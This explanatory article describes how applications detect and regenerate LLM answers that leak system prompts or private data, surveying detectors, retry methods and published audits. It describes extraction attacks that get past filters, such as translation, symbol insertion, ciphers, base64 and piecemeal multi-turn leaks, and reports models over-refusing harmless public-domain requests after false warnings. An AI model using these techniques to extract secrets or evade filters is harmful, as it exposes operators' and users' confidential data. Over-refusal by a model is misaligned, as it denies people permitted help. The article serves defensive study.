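# Regenerating a language model's response after a detected leak: how it works and whether it prevents disclosure

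## What is regeneration after a detected leak, and what is it meant to protect?

Regeneration after a detected leak is a safeguard for applications that run on large language models, the systems that write the text in products such as ChatGPT. Before the application sends an answer, a separate check searches it for information that the user must not see. If the check finds any, the application discards the answer, has the model write another, and sends the new one. The user receives one reply and, if everything works, cannot tell whether it was the model's first attempt or its second.

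Operators mostly want regeneration to protect the system prompt, the hidden instructions they place before every user's message to set the model's role, tone and limits. Many companies build on the same few models, so the prompt may be the main difference between one product and its rivals. Some prompts also contain information that should never have been put there, such as access codes.

### From query to reply

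*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tests a defence of this kind on an assistant that helps people draft emails. The assistant's system prompt sets a 100-word limit, and the attacker tries to learn that number.

Suppose a user asks for a polite note to decline an invitation. The application adds the system prompt to the request and passes both to the model, which writes a 70-word email. The email is a draft until the application releases it. A detector checks the draft for protected content and finds none, so the application releases the email to the user.

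Another user asks the assistant how long its emails may be. The model's draft mentions a 100-word limit, and the detector flags it. The application discards the draft and asks the model the same question again, replacing the real prompt with a harmless dummy of similar length that describes a general-purpose assistant. Without the real prompt, the model can only answer in general terms, perhaps that it will write emails of any length the user likes. That answer is wrong about the product. Jiang and colleagues accept that a replacement may follow the operator's instructions less closely than the original did.

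An application could also keep the real prompt in place and generate another response, which is called resampling. This can work only because a language model's answer to the same prompt can vary. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the application usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. One early draw can change the rest of the answer, so the question about email length may yield the number in one draft, something vague in the next and a refusal in a third. A patient attacker benefits from the same randomness, since asking again takes almost no effort.

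An application can also handle a flagged draft by blocking or redacting it. Blocking replaces the draft with a refusal or with nothing. Redaction keeps the draft but cuts or masks the offending words, which leaves a visible gap where the secret was. The "regenerate" button in many chat products is a separate feature. The user presses it after reading the first answer, whether or not a detector has run, so someone looking for a secret can use it to try again. The model typically writes the new answer from the same context (everything it receives for one request, including hidden instructions).

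### Three kinds of protected content

The word limit is the easiest kind of information to guard because it is fixed text that the operator wrote and has on file. A detector can compare each draft with that text. It can also use statistics that the operator prepared in advance on how the model writes with and without the prompt, which is roughly what Jiang and colleagues do. The comparison is still difficult because a draft can reveal the prompt in French or in paraphrase, and a draft that reveals only the number 100 shares almost no wording with the prompt.

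Retrieved and personal data change from one request to the next. The assistant may fetch a customer's record, a company document or last week's messages before it answers, and nobody can prepare statistics for text that doesn't exist yet. Jiang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, because the application would have to estimate its reference distributions for each new prompt while the user waits. They suggest storing the estimates for a limited set of prompt templates or using a smaller model to approximate them, but they don't test the second idea.

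Whether a response is a leak also depends on who is asking and where the data will go. A customer's home address is a correct answer when that customer asks for it and a leak when a stranger does, so a detector that looks only at the draft cannot tell the two apart. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public Slack channel caused the company's assistant to leak data from a victim's private channels through a malicious link. The victim presumably had the right to read that data, so the harm lay in where the link would send it.

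A language model can sometimes reproduce text memorised from its training data word for word. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that in 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to recite training data, including real people's email addresses and phone numbers, by having it repeat a single word endlessly, and that OpenAI patched the fault. Because memorised text is in neither the prompt nor any fetched document, a detector has nothing at hand to compare the draft with. It needs a searchable copy of the training data, which a company that rents a model will seldom have, or it must rely on patterns such as the format of a phone number. A pattern can't distinguish a private number from one that a business prints on its website.

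### The attacker

Studies of prompt extraction mostly assume the same opponent, someone who uses the application as any customer would. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, the attacker sends queries q₁ to qₖ, collects the responses r₁ to rₖ, and computes a guess

g = recon(r₁, …, rₖ),

where recon stands for any method of reconstruction the attacker likes. The attacker cannot inspect the model's weights or internal states, and cannot read the probabilities that it assigned to each token. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, make similar assumptions and put no ceiling on the number of queries. The attacker of Zoppi Serpa and colleagues may also switch languages, hold long conversations and change tactics after a refusal.

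In the formula, the guess depends on all the responses together, but a detector of the kind described above checks only one draft at a time. Several responses that each look harmless could therefore reveal the secret when combined.

The queries also don't have to look hostile. A new user may innocently ask an assistant to describe itself or explain how it can help, and the reply will draw heavily on the role description in the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues therefore test their defence against ordinary questions as well as crafted ones. Harmless-looking queries weaken any protection that inspects only incoming messages. Yang and colleagues tried DataSentinel, a detector for prompt injection (text that hijacks a model into doing some other task), on their collection of extraction queries, and it caught 38.3% of them. Its designers built it for a different job, and many extraction queries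 contain no hijacking pattern for it to find. A check on the draft does inspect the text that is about to be sent to the user.

### Why operators check outputs at all

The cheapest protection is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. Two measurements from 2026 suggest how little weight it can bear.

In June, Yang and colleagues reported testing 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They used extraction queries already circulating in open security communities and sent each query ten times because the answers vary randomly. Leak rates ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms, and 1,064 applications leaked in total.

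The researchers had no copies of the true prompts, so they asked developers for confirmation where contact details were available. Otherwise, they counted a leak if at least seven of the ten repeats gave consistent content and two researchers, reading the logs separately, agreed. A model that repeatedly invented the same plausible prompt would meet these criteria, so the totals may be somewhat high, but this seems unlikely to account for rates above 80%. Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), whom Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite, got a similar result from a much larger sample on a single platform, where 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were open to extraction.

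About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure in their prompts, which means that some 550 developers told the model not to reveal the prompt and it did so anyway. The 52% does not show how much such an instruction helps, because Yang and colleagues could read only the prompts that leaked and so have no matching share for the 136 applications that did not leak.

Most of what leaked was the application's own instructions, enough for a rival to copy it. Text from private knowledge bases appeared in 4.7% of the leaking applications, the developer's personal details in 2.9%, and access credentials in 1.6%, or about 17 applications. One of these was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key to a paid map service. Its developer cancelled the key after the researchers contacted them. Yang and colleagues also cite CVE-2024-5184, a publicly registered vulnerability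 in an email assistant, which crafted messages could induce to expose its system prompt and bypass its controls.

In November, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues audited models, whereas Yang and colleagues had tested finished products. They gave the same system prompt to 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to extract the code. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. It could not test the other 17, for instance because they produced only audio. Elaborate methods were rarely necessary. A single request to translate the instructions into French, or to reword them in simpler English, was enough for 183 of the 296.

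Many of the 50 models that didn't reveal the code are among the newest, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. This looks like progress in training models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. The authors don't call these models secure, though, because a failed attack shows only that those particular attempts failed. A successful attack is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the model output the code at least once. The code was a meaningless string, so a model that revealed it might still protect a credit-card number.

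The audit tested no output filters, but it counted a capture only if the exact code appeared in the response. A filter that searched each draft for the code as plain text would therefore have stopped all 296 captures. An attacker who ran into such a filter would presumably ask for the code backwards or in pieces, and the audit did not count leaks of that sort. Even so, this simple check would have worked better than the strongly worded instruction to the model, at least until attackers adapted.

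Security guidance also recommends checking outputs, after first keeping secrets out of the prompt. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It says that credentials belong in systems the model cannot reach directly, and that ordinary deterministic software should decide who may do what. For other risks, OWASP prefers using an independent system to inspect outputs over relying on instructions in the prompt. The 2026 edition, published on 4 August according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, renames the entry "hidden context exposure". Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the entry now covers any context not meant for users that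 an attacker can read back, which would include retrieved documents as well as prompts. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists it eighth of ten.

OWASP's first piece of advice prevents the worst leaks without a detector, because a key that the developer never put in the prompt cannot leak from it. Regeneration is meant to protect the remaining content, which the model needs to do its work. It cannot hide all of that content. OWASP warns that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the application. For example, if the email assistant never exceeds 100 words, however long a message the user requests, anyone who counts can guess the limit. Jiang and colleagues concede that perfect privacy would require not giving the model the prompt at all.

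### What has to go right

Within those bounds, regeneration protects the word limit only if three conditions all hold.

Regeneration starts only if the detector catches the leak. If a draft states the limit in another language or hints at it, and the detector passes the draft as clean, the application sends it.

The replacement must not contain any secrets. If the real prompt is still in the context, the second draft can contain the number just as the first did.

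The replacement must also not reveal that the detector caught anything. An attacker can ask the assistant to repeat sentences that each name a different limit, then look for the one it handles differently. When Jiang and colleagues had their system return an empty reply to every flagged draft, the empty replies clustered around 100. Models can give a similar sign even without a filter. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues found two models that refused more often to repeat a list of random strings when the list included a fragment of the secret code.

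## How does a system decide that a draft contains protected content?

Every detector compares the draft with a reference, which can be the protected text itself, a numerical summary of that text's meaning, or statistics on how the model writes when it leaks and when it doesn't. This choice largely determines which disguised leaks the detector misses.

Suppose the email assistant's prompt contains a random access code and the rule "Keep every email under 100 words". A detector that detects leaks of the code almost perfectly can be nearly useless for detecting leaks of the rule.

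### Exact string match

The simplest detector searches the draft for the protected string, like the "find" command in a text editor. It needs a copy of the string but no access to the model. It always gives the same result for the same draft, regardless of what the user has written. If the string is a random code, false alarms are rare because a harmless answer is very unlikely to contain the same characters by chance.

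Exact matching misses protected text if its characters change in any way. The model can put spaces between the characters of the code or convert it to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The model can alter prose in even more ways, because it can also translate or reword the text.

A detector that searches for the whole protected text can miss a nearly perfect copy, even if nobody disguised it deliberately. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract "skills", files of instructions that AI agents load for particular jobs. The coding agent Codex never produced an exact copy under any of their twelve attack styles, even though the comparison ignored case and spacing. In six of the twelve, however, a measure of word overlap between its answers and the file exceeded 99%. Wang and colleagues attribute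 most of the discrepancy to encoding artefacts in Codex's output.

### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

The best published result for a detector comes from this simple family. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. The prompt also contained five ordinary instructions and a persona name, SecureBot. They switched off the model's built-in safety filters so that the test would measure only the added defences.

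A separate attacking system, also running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, it scored the responses, rewrote the most successful attacks and tried some new approaches. The researchers tested nine configurations, including an output filter that blocked any response containing substrings of the system prompt.

The filter let through none of 15,000 attacks. Defences that screened the user's message or gave the model extra instructions did much worse. The attacker reached near-complete disclosure in round 39 against input screening, round 49 against written security rules and round 84 against markers that set off the user's text as data. It took until round 247 against an instruction to rank the system prompt above the user, and until round 277 against security rules repeated at both ends of the prompt.

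With all the other defences combined and only the output filter removed, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too low to include any of the three secrets. This result is milder than the paper's summary, in which every defence that relied on the model broke.

Deep and colleagues scored each response for leaks, adding 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the persona name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more consecutive words from the prompt. They counted any score above zero as a leak. The scorer found secrets by a plain substring search, so it missed secret tokens that were encoded in base64, spelled out letter by letter, or only half revealed. It also added nothing for paraphrased instructions. A score of zero therefore doesn't rule out disclosure in any of these forms.

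The filter and the scorer checked for much the same thing, so a response that had passed the filter could hardly score above zero. The result mainly confirms that the filter's code worked. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scorer miss paraphrases and encoded output.

The score also guided the attacking system. An attack that extracted the token in base64 would have scored zero, so the system would have been unlikely to build on it. The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence about an attacker who knows about a filter and tries to evade it.

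Some smaller reservations remain. The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each of the two configurations that included the filter. The researchers did not test attacks that build up over several messages. Six of the seven authors give addresses at Swept AI, which sells this kind of security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

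The result still supports the narrow conclusion that a filter in ordinary code will stop a model from releasing a short list of fixed, unusual strings verbatim, and that instructions to the model won't do so reliably. This is the easiest case for any detector because the operator has the complete list and nothing on it is likely to appear in an innocent answer.

The persona name fits that description less well. No response received the 0.10 score for containing "SecureBot". The filter probably blocked the answers that contained the name, though the assistant may never have given it in thousands of answers. If so, the filter would also block an answer that gives the name to a customer who asks whom they are talking to. All the prompts in the experiment were attacks, so the false alarm rate was not measured.

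### N-gram overlap

An operator can protect prose with an n-gram detector, which checks whether a draft shares a run of n consecutive words with the protected text. A 5-gram detector flags any draft that shares five consecutive words. The rule "Keep every email under 100 words" contains two 5-grams, and a draft that repeats either one is flagged. The detector needs only the text, and it catches excerpts that a search for the whole prompt would miss.

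*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) tested a filter that returned an empty answer whenever it found a 5-gram overlap between the response and the prompt. The paper's basic attack had recovered most prompts by getting models to repeat them. The filter reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 13-billion-parameter open model.

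The attacker then asked the model to disguise its output, either by placing a symbol between every two words, which the attacker later removed, or by applying a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. A prompt counted as recovered if the result contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. Against the filter, the attacker recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B and 24% to 46% from Vicuna-33B, depending on the collection of prompts, but almost none from the small Alpaca-7B.

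Most of the successful attacks used inserted symbols, since none of the three models could apply the cipher reliably. Alpaca's prompts stayed safe largely because Alpaca was bad at following instructions. Current models can handle far harder transformations than these older ones, so an operator who upgrades the model without changing the filter may weaken the protection. Stripping symbols from the draft before comparing it would stop this trick, but the operator would have to anticipate each new one.

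Translation alone can evade a 5-gram filter, because a Japanese version of an English prompt shares no five-word run with it. Zhang and colleagues extracted what appeared to be Bing Chat's system prompt by asking for it in Japanese. The same request in English failed, probably because Microsoft had a filter against verbatim output. *PSM* (2025), which describes another method for protecting prompts, notes the same weakness in 5-gram filters when an attacker asks for a translation or paraphrase.

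A filter that checks for overlapping text can miss paraphrases. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) measured how often an attacker could extract medical reference texts that an application had fetched for its model. A filter that removed answers with more than 95% overlap cut verbatim extraction from 97.0% to 0%, but cut paraphrased extraction only from 65.4% to 43.0%.

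Even a slight paraphrase of the email rule can evade a detector that looks for matching strings of words. "I stick to 100 words at most" reveals the limit but shares only two consecutive words with the rule. A detector that flags two-word overlaps would catch it, but it would also flag the reply to any customer who asks for a cover letter of 100 words.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

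cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A detector can use an embedding model to convert the draft and the protected text into vectors, then compute their cosine similarity. The similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and is lower for unrelated texts. The detector flags the draft if the similarity is above a set threshold. This method can catch a paraphrase that shares no phrase with the original.

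Jiang and colleagues built a detector that uses embedding similarity to compare with their own. They set its threshold according to how similar answers are to the prompt when the model has never received it. The detector missed leaks in French because its embedding model, trained mainly on English, gave the French text a very different embedding from the prompt's. With Mistral 7B as the target, attackers still obtained answers with an average similarity of 80.2 out of 100 to the true prompt, compared with 73.5 when the model had no prompt to leak.

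A multilingual embedding model would presumably fix most of that, as Jiang and colleagues more or less concede, but other gaps would remain. An embedding summarises the draft as a whole, so a long answer about holiday plans that mentions the word limit once has roughly the same embedding as one that doesn't mention it. A base64 string has hardly any meaning for the embedding to capture. And an email assistant's prompt and harmless answers are both mostly about emails, which raises their similarity even when nothing has leaked.

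### A second model as judge

A language model can also compare the draft with the protected text and estimate how much of that text the draft contains. This requires an extra model call for each draft, and the model must be given the protected text. But it can recognise translations, summaries and rewordings without a separate rule for each.

Wang and colleagues combined a judge with a count of overlapping words. Their judge, GPT-5.4, gave each answer a leakage ratio between 0 and 1. The system removed an answer if the ratio exceeded 0.60 or the word overlap exceeded 0.80. Filtering reduced the share of attacks that yielded an exact copy of the protected file from 46–72%, depending on the attack style, to zero. The average leakage ratio fell from 0.76–0.95 to 0–0.39, and the researchers report no false alarms.

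The thresholds explain some of the remaining leakage. An answer with a leakage ratio of 0.55 passes, although the judge estimates that it discloses more than half of the file. Disclosing that much might be tolerable for a long set of instructions, but not for a password. Wang and colleagues also used the same leakage scores to filter answers and to evaluate the filter, so their test couldn't reveal leaks that the judge missed.

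Because a judge is a language model, an attacker who partly controls the draft can try to insert instructions for the judge, a weakness the simpler detectors lack. Deep and colleagues recommend adding a judge to string matching to catch paraphrases, but warn that it must run outside the user's influence or it will fail as the model's own defences did. Full isolation is hard because the judge has to read the draft. Encoded content may also escape detection, since a judge can only flag what it manages to decode.

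### A statistical test on the model's own probabilities

PromptKeeper's detector uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the draft's tokens, rather than comparing the draft with the prompt's wording. When a model repeats text from its context, each next token is nearly certain because the original text determines it. Translation constrains the choice almost as much. When the model composes freely, many continuations are plausible, so each gets a lower probability. An unusually predictable draft may therefore be a copy of existing text.

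Jiang and colleagues set this up as a hypothesis test. Write p for the system prompt, q for the user's query and r for the draft. The two hypotheses are

H₀: I(r; p) > 0 (the draft carries information about the prompt)

H₁: I(r; p) = 0 (it carries none),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero only if the two are independent.

The null hypothesis, the one that stands until the evidence overturns it, is that a leak exists. This reverses the usual arrangement and makes the paper's vocabulary easy to misread. To "reject the null hypothesis" is to declare the draft clean. A "false positive" is a leaking draft that the test declares clean, in other words a miss. The significance level α is accordingly the target miss rate. (A footnote in the paper describes a "true positive" as a correctly detected leak. Under the paper's own hypotheses,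 it should be a clean draft that the test correctly passes.)

The test reduces the draft to one number, its mean log-likelihood. For a draft of n tokens r₁ to rₙ,

M(r; p, q) = (1/n) Σ log Pr[rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁],

where the sum runs over all n tokens. (The paper divides by n − 1, which makes little difference.) M is always negative or zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the draft was. The application needs no extra run of the model to compute it, because the model produced these probabilities while it wrote the draft.

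Before the service opens, the operator prepares two reference distributions by fitting one Gaussian (bell curve) to the M values of clean answers and another to those of leaking answers. To produce the clean answers, the model runs without the system prompt and lists questions that it could handle better than a search engine. To produce the leaking answers, the model runs with the system prompt and receives a query meant to extract it in many languages.

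When a draft arrives, the detector reads off the height of each curve at the draft's M and takes the ratio:

Λ = g_leak(M) / g_clean(M).

A large Λ means that the value is more typical of leaks. The test classifies the draft as clean if Λ falls below a cutoff c, which the operator chooses so that a leaking draft falls below it with probability α, the miss rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test with the same miss rate passes more clean drafts, provided that the test uses the exact distributions of leaking and clean drafts. This test uses fitted bell curves instead, so the guarantee covers only telling those two curves apart.

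#### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the leaking curve has mean −0.30, the clean curve has mean −0.80, and both have a standard deviation of 0.20. The ratio then simplifies to

log Λ = (M + 0.55) / 0.08.

With α = 0.05, the cutoff is the value of M that 5% of leaking drafts fall below, which is −0.30 − 1.645 × 0.20 ≈ −0.63 and corresponds to c ≈ 0.37. The detector flags every draft with M above −0.63.

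A four-token draft with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has M ≈ −0.30 and Λ ≈ 23, so the detector flags it. A draft with probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 has M ≈ −0.83 and Λ ≈ 0.03, so it passes. The detector also flags about 20% of clean drafts, because their M is above −0.63.

#### The assumptions behind the test

Taken literally, the null hypothesis is true of almost every useful draft, because answers affected by a prompt contain some information about it. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat zero leakage as a reference point rather than a realistic goal. In practice, the test checks whether a draft resembles the leaks in the reference set, so α bounds the miss rate only for leaks of that kind.

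The reference set may not contain leaked prompts. The query used to generate it, as printed in the paper, asks for translations of an instruction to repeat everything above. A model that took the query literally would translate only that instruction, without revealing the prompt. The authors expect the answers to leak the prompt in different languages, but they don't report checking that they did. The attacks in their evaluation are also mostly requests to repeat or translate, so it gives little evidence of how well the method detects leaks that are encoded or only hinted at.

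A single average can hide a short leak in a long draft. In the invented example, suppose a draft has 60 tokens of ordinary email with an average log-likelihood of −0.85, followed by ten tokens that state the word limit, with an average of −0.30. The whole draft has M ≈ −0.77, so it passes as clean, and it would pass even with α = 0.01. The average can also cause a harmless draft to be flagged, because a stock phrase such as "I'd be happy to help with that" is highly predictable but reveals nothing.

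The clean curve also assumes that the prompt shares no information with the model, since a prompt that told the model nothing new would be redundant. But real prompts are partly redundant. Many tell the model to be polite and concise, which it would have been anyway, and people often have a model write the prompt for them. Jiang and colleagues' test prompts include a set written by GPT-3.5 and a public list that may well be in the training data of the models they tested. When the prompt and the model overlap, an answer that leaks nothing can look like a leak.

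The clean curve may also be too narrow. Yang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on questions suited to real applications and found its answers markedly less useful. They attribute this to false alarms, because answers to open-ended questions vary much more in likelihood than the method assumes. If the true spread in the invented example were 0.40 but the operator had fitted 0.20, the false alarm rate would rise from about 20% to about 33% at the same settings.

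Finally, the application needs the probability of every token in the draft, and many companies that rent out models don't supply this in full. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues ran their tests only on open models. They suggest using a smaller stand-in model for changing prompts, though they didn't test this, and such a model might also estimate the missing probabilities. Where the probabilities are available, the method has an advantage over an English embedding model, because a model that can leak its prompt in French can also assign probabilities to French text.

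### Facts that a draft reveals without quoting

The access code leaks only if its characters appear in some form, but the word limit can leak in an answer that contains neither "100" nor "words". If a user asks whether the assistant could write a 150-word email and the draft is "No", that answer would reveal something about the limit. String matching and n-gram overlap would find nothing in the draft, and its embedding would be the same as for a refusal of almost any other request. PromptKeeper would have to decide from one or two tokens.

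A judge that received the question along with the draft might detect that the draft tells a customer what the product can do. It would then have to decide whether that is a leak, and the operator may not have decided that either. Jiang and colleagues identify this as a basic difficulty, since it is often unclear which part of a prompt is private, and the answer depends on context. An operator can define a password leak in one line of code, but for a business rule, someone has to write a policy before any detector can apply it.

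All these detectors check one draft at a time, so they also miss protected content leaked in pieces over several turns. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AdvGuard, a system that monitors the whole session. AdvGuard first screens each query by itself, then links it to the most similar earlier one. A trained classifier examines clusters of linked queries for repeated attempts to extract the same information. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary traffic, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries.

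AdvGuard does not process the drafts, so it cannot detect whether anything has leaked. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who use several accounts. They present session-level evidence as a complement to checks on single messages. An operator could run AdvGuard alongside any of the draft detectors.

### Misses and false alarms

All these detectors except the exact search have a setting that can be adjusted to reduce missed leaks at the expense of more false alarms, or the reverse. Matching 3-grams instead of 5-grams, or lowering the similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, catches more leaks but also flags more drafts that contain no protected content. In PromptKeeper the setting is α, and Jiang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.5.

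The invented curves from the worked example show how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 drafts leak and that the curves describe the drafts accurately.

| Target miss rate (α) | False alarm rate | Leaks missed, of 100 | Clean drafts flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 43% | 1 | about 4,270 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 5 | about 1,940 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 20 | about 480 |
| 0.50 | 0.6% | 50 | about 60 |

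Leaks are rare in this example, so in every row most of the flagged drafts are clean, though only by a narrow margin in the last. At α = 0.05, the system replaces about 20 harmless answers for each leak it stops. Moving the cutoff lowers one error rate but raises the other, while a better detector, whose curves lie further apart, could lower both.

Wang and colleagues ran two detectors and flagged a draft if either one detected a leak. This catches everything that each detector would catch alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both. An exact search for a random code adds almost no false alarms, so an operator has little reason to leave it out, whatever other detectors are running.

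The right cutoff depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If the system blocks flagged drafts, a false alarm leaves the customer without an answer. If it regenerates them, the customer still gets a reply, so the operator can use a stricter cutoff. But if the replacement comes from a dummy prompt, a false alarm gives the customer a generic reply instead of a specialised one. The email assistant, for example, might answer an ordinary request with 300 words.

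## How is the replacement answer produced, and can it leak too?

When the detector flags a draft, the application needs a replacement answer. The context the model receives when writing the replacement mainly determines what it can disclose. A model cannot reproduce an access code that is absent from its context unless it memorised the code in training.

When the detector flags a draft that mentions the email assistant's 100-word limit, the application can respond to the user's question in five ways.

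| Method | What the model receives for the new answer | Does that include the word limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The real system prompt and the question | Yes |
| Retry with feedback | The same, plus a note on what went wrong and often the flagged draft | Yes, usually more than once |
| Rewriting | The flagged draft and an instruction to change it | Yes |
| Generating without the secret | A dummy prompt and the question | No, unless another part of the context contains it |
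| Abstention | Nothing, because the application sends a fixed message | No |

### Resampling from the same context

Resampling needs no extra prompt or second model, and the new answer follows the operator's instructions as closely as the first. However, each new draft is also as likely to leak as the first was. If a query extracts the word limit seven times in ten, the second draft also leaks seven times in ten, and three drafts in a row all leak about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Each new draft also adds a chance that the detector will miss a disguised leak.

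Resampling fails if the application always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding, or temperature 0). The model then produces the same or nearly the same draft, and the detector flags it again.

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) measured how often plain retries repair a bad answer. They collected 4,276 answers from four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had an automatic evaluator score them on eight qualities such as fairness, reliability and privacy. They allowed up to three retries for each of the 426 answers that scored below 7 out of 10. Without any feedback, 49.1% reached the passing mark. Only 3.7% of all the answers failed on privacy, so this figure doesn't estimate how often retries fix leaks. The success rate for a leak would depend on how reliably the attacker's query works.

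### Retrying with feedback

An obvious improvement is to tell the model what was wrong with its answer. When Verma and colleagues passed the evaluator's comments back to the model that wrote the answer, the success rate rose from 49.1% to 60.3%. On the five qualities they considered fixable, it rose from 79.8% to 86.6%. Twenty-one answers ended up worse. All three researchers work at Responsible AI Labs, which makes RAIL Guard, and its evaluator both supplied the feedback and measured whether the answer had improved.

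Precise feedback about a leak has to name the secret. For example, telling the model not to mention the 100-word limit puts the number in the context again. Feedback about a missing disclaimer doesn't have this problem, because it only needs to tell the model what to add. A vaguer instruction, such as a reminder to keep internal rules private, avoids repeating the secret, but it resembles the instructions that about 550 developers in the study by Yang and colleagues had already put in their prompts without success.

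Quoting the flagged draft in the retry prompt is riskier when the leak is memorised text. On the first attempt, the model had to recall the passage from its weights. On the retry, it only has to copy the passage from its context.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a retry prompt of this kind in *SHIELD*, a system for stopping models from reproducing copyrighted books and lyrics. Its detector looks for runs of text that match a stored collection of protected works. Another component then checks whether the matched work is still in copyright by searching Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, and, if the work isn't there, querying an AI search service. If the work is in copyright, the model receives the flagged draft, a statement that the draft breaks copyright law, an instruction to use none of its material, and a few examples. In the examples, an assistant refuses to recite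 the first line of a Harry Potter novel but answers a question about who Harry's best friend is.

Liu and colleagues tested this version on Llama 3 8B with requests for the openings of 50 copyrighted best-sellers. They combined the requests with 76 jailbreak templates, ready-made wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. The refusal rate rose from 13.9% to 96.8%, and the longest passage the model copied word for word fell from 98 words to 8. In the paper's larger tests, on eight models, SHIELD checked the user's request before the model had written anything, so those tests are not evidence about regeneration.

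The model mostly followed the retry prompt, even though the prompt contained the text the model was told to avoid. Repeating eight words does little harm if they come from a novel, but could reveal an access code if they come from a system prompt. The paper describes no further check on the second answer.

A retry prompt that wrongly reports a violation can also make a model refuse a harmless request. Liu and colleagues sent their warning and examples along with requests for books in the public domain. Llama 2 refused 64% of these requests, Llama 3 refused 96%, and Mistral refused all of them. Without the warning, none of the three refused more than 4%. SHIELD therefore looks up the copyright status first. A detector for confidential prompts has no equivalent register, so its false alarms would go straight into the retry prompt.

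Generating twice took only 57% longer than generating once, because the second answer was usually a short refusal. A replacement of normal length would take longer.

### Rewriting the leaking draft

The application can also have a model edit the flagged draft instead of asking the question again, which can preserve the good parts of the draft. When Verma and colleagues had a separate model rewrite the failing answers, 96.9% passed within three rounds, but the average usefulness score fell from 4.70 to 3.65 out of 5. The rewriting model probably removed useful detail along with the faults.

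A rewriting model doesn't need the system prompt, and without it can't reveal any part that the draft left out. But it does receive whatever the draft leaked, and could repeat it. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a system that reduces this risk by masking personal data first. A detector replaces names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders such as [PERSON]. If the answer then breaks some other policy, the system prompts the model to revise or redact the offending passage, and checks the result before delivery. The model can't recover a phone number from a placeholder, but it could still repeat one that the detector missed.

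#### BloomScrub

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turns rewriting into a repeated procedure called BloomScrub. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested the 5-gram filter.) BloomScrub is meant to stop a model from quoting long passages of copyrighted text while still letting it use the facts in them.

The detector has to compare each draft with a very large collection of documents, so it uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of what a set contains. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts the item into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, it computes the same positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the item was never added, so the filter never misses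 an item that is in the set. If all of them are 1, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set those bits, so the filter can raise a false alarm.

BloomScrub then works as follows:

1. The operator adds every run of 25 consecutive characters in the protected documents to the filter, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation.
2. The detector looks up every 25-character run in the draft, moving along one character at a time. It joins k consecutive matches into one quote of 25 + k − 1 characters, so 26 matches in a row make a 50-character quote.
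3. If the longest quote is shorter than a threshold τ, the application releases the draft.
4. Otherwise, a rewriting model receives the draft and an instruction to paraphrase it, keep its meaning, and completely reword the longest quote.
5. The detector checks the new version, and the process repeats up to a limit, which the researchers set at five rewrites.
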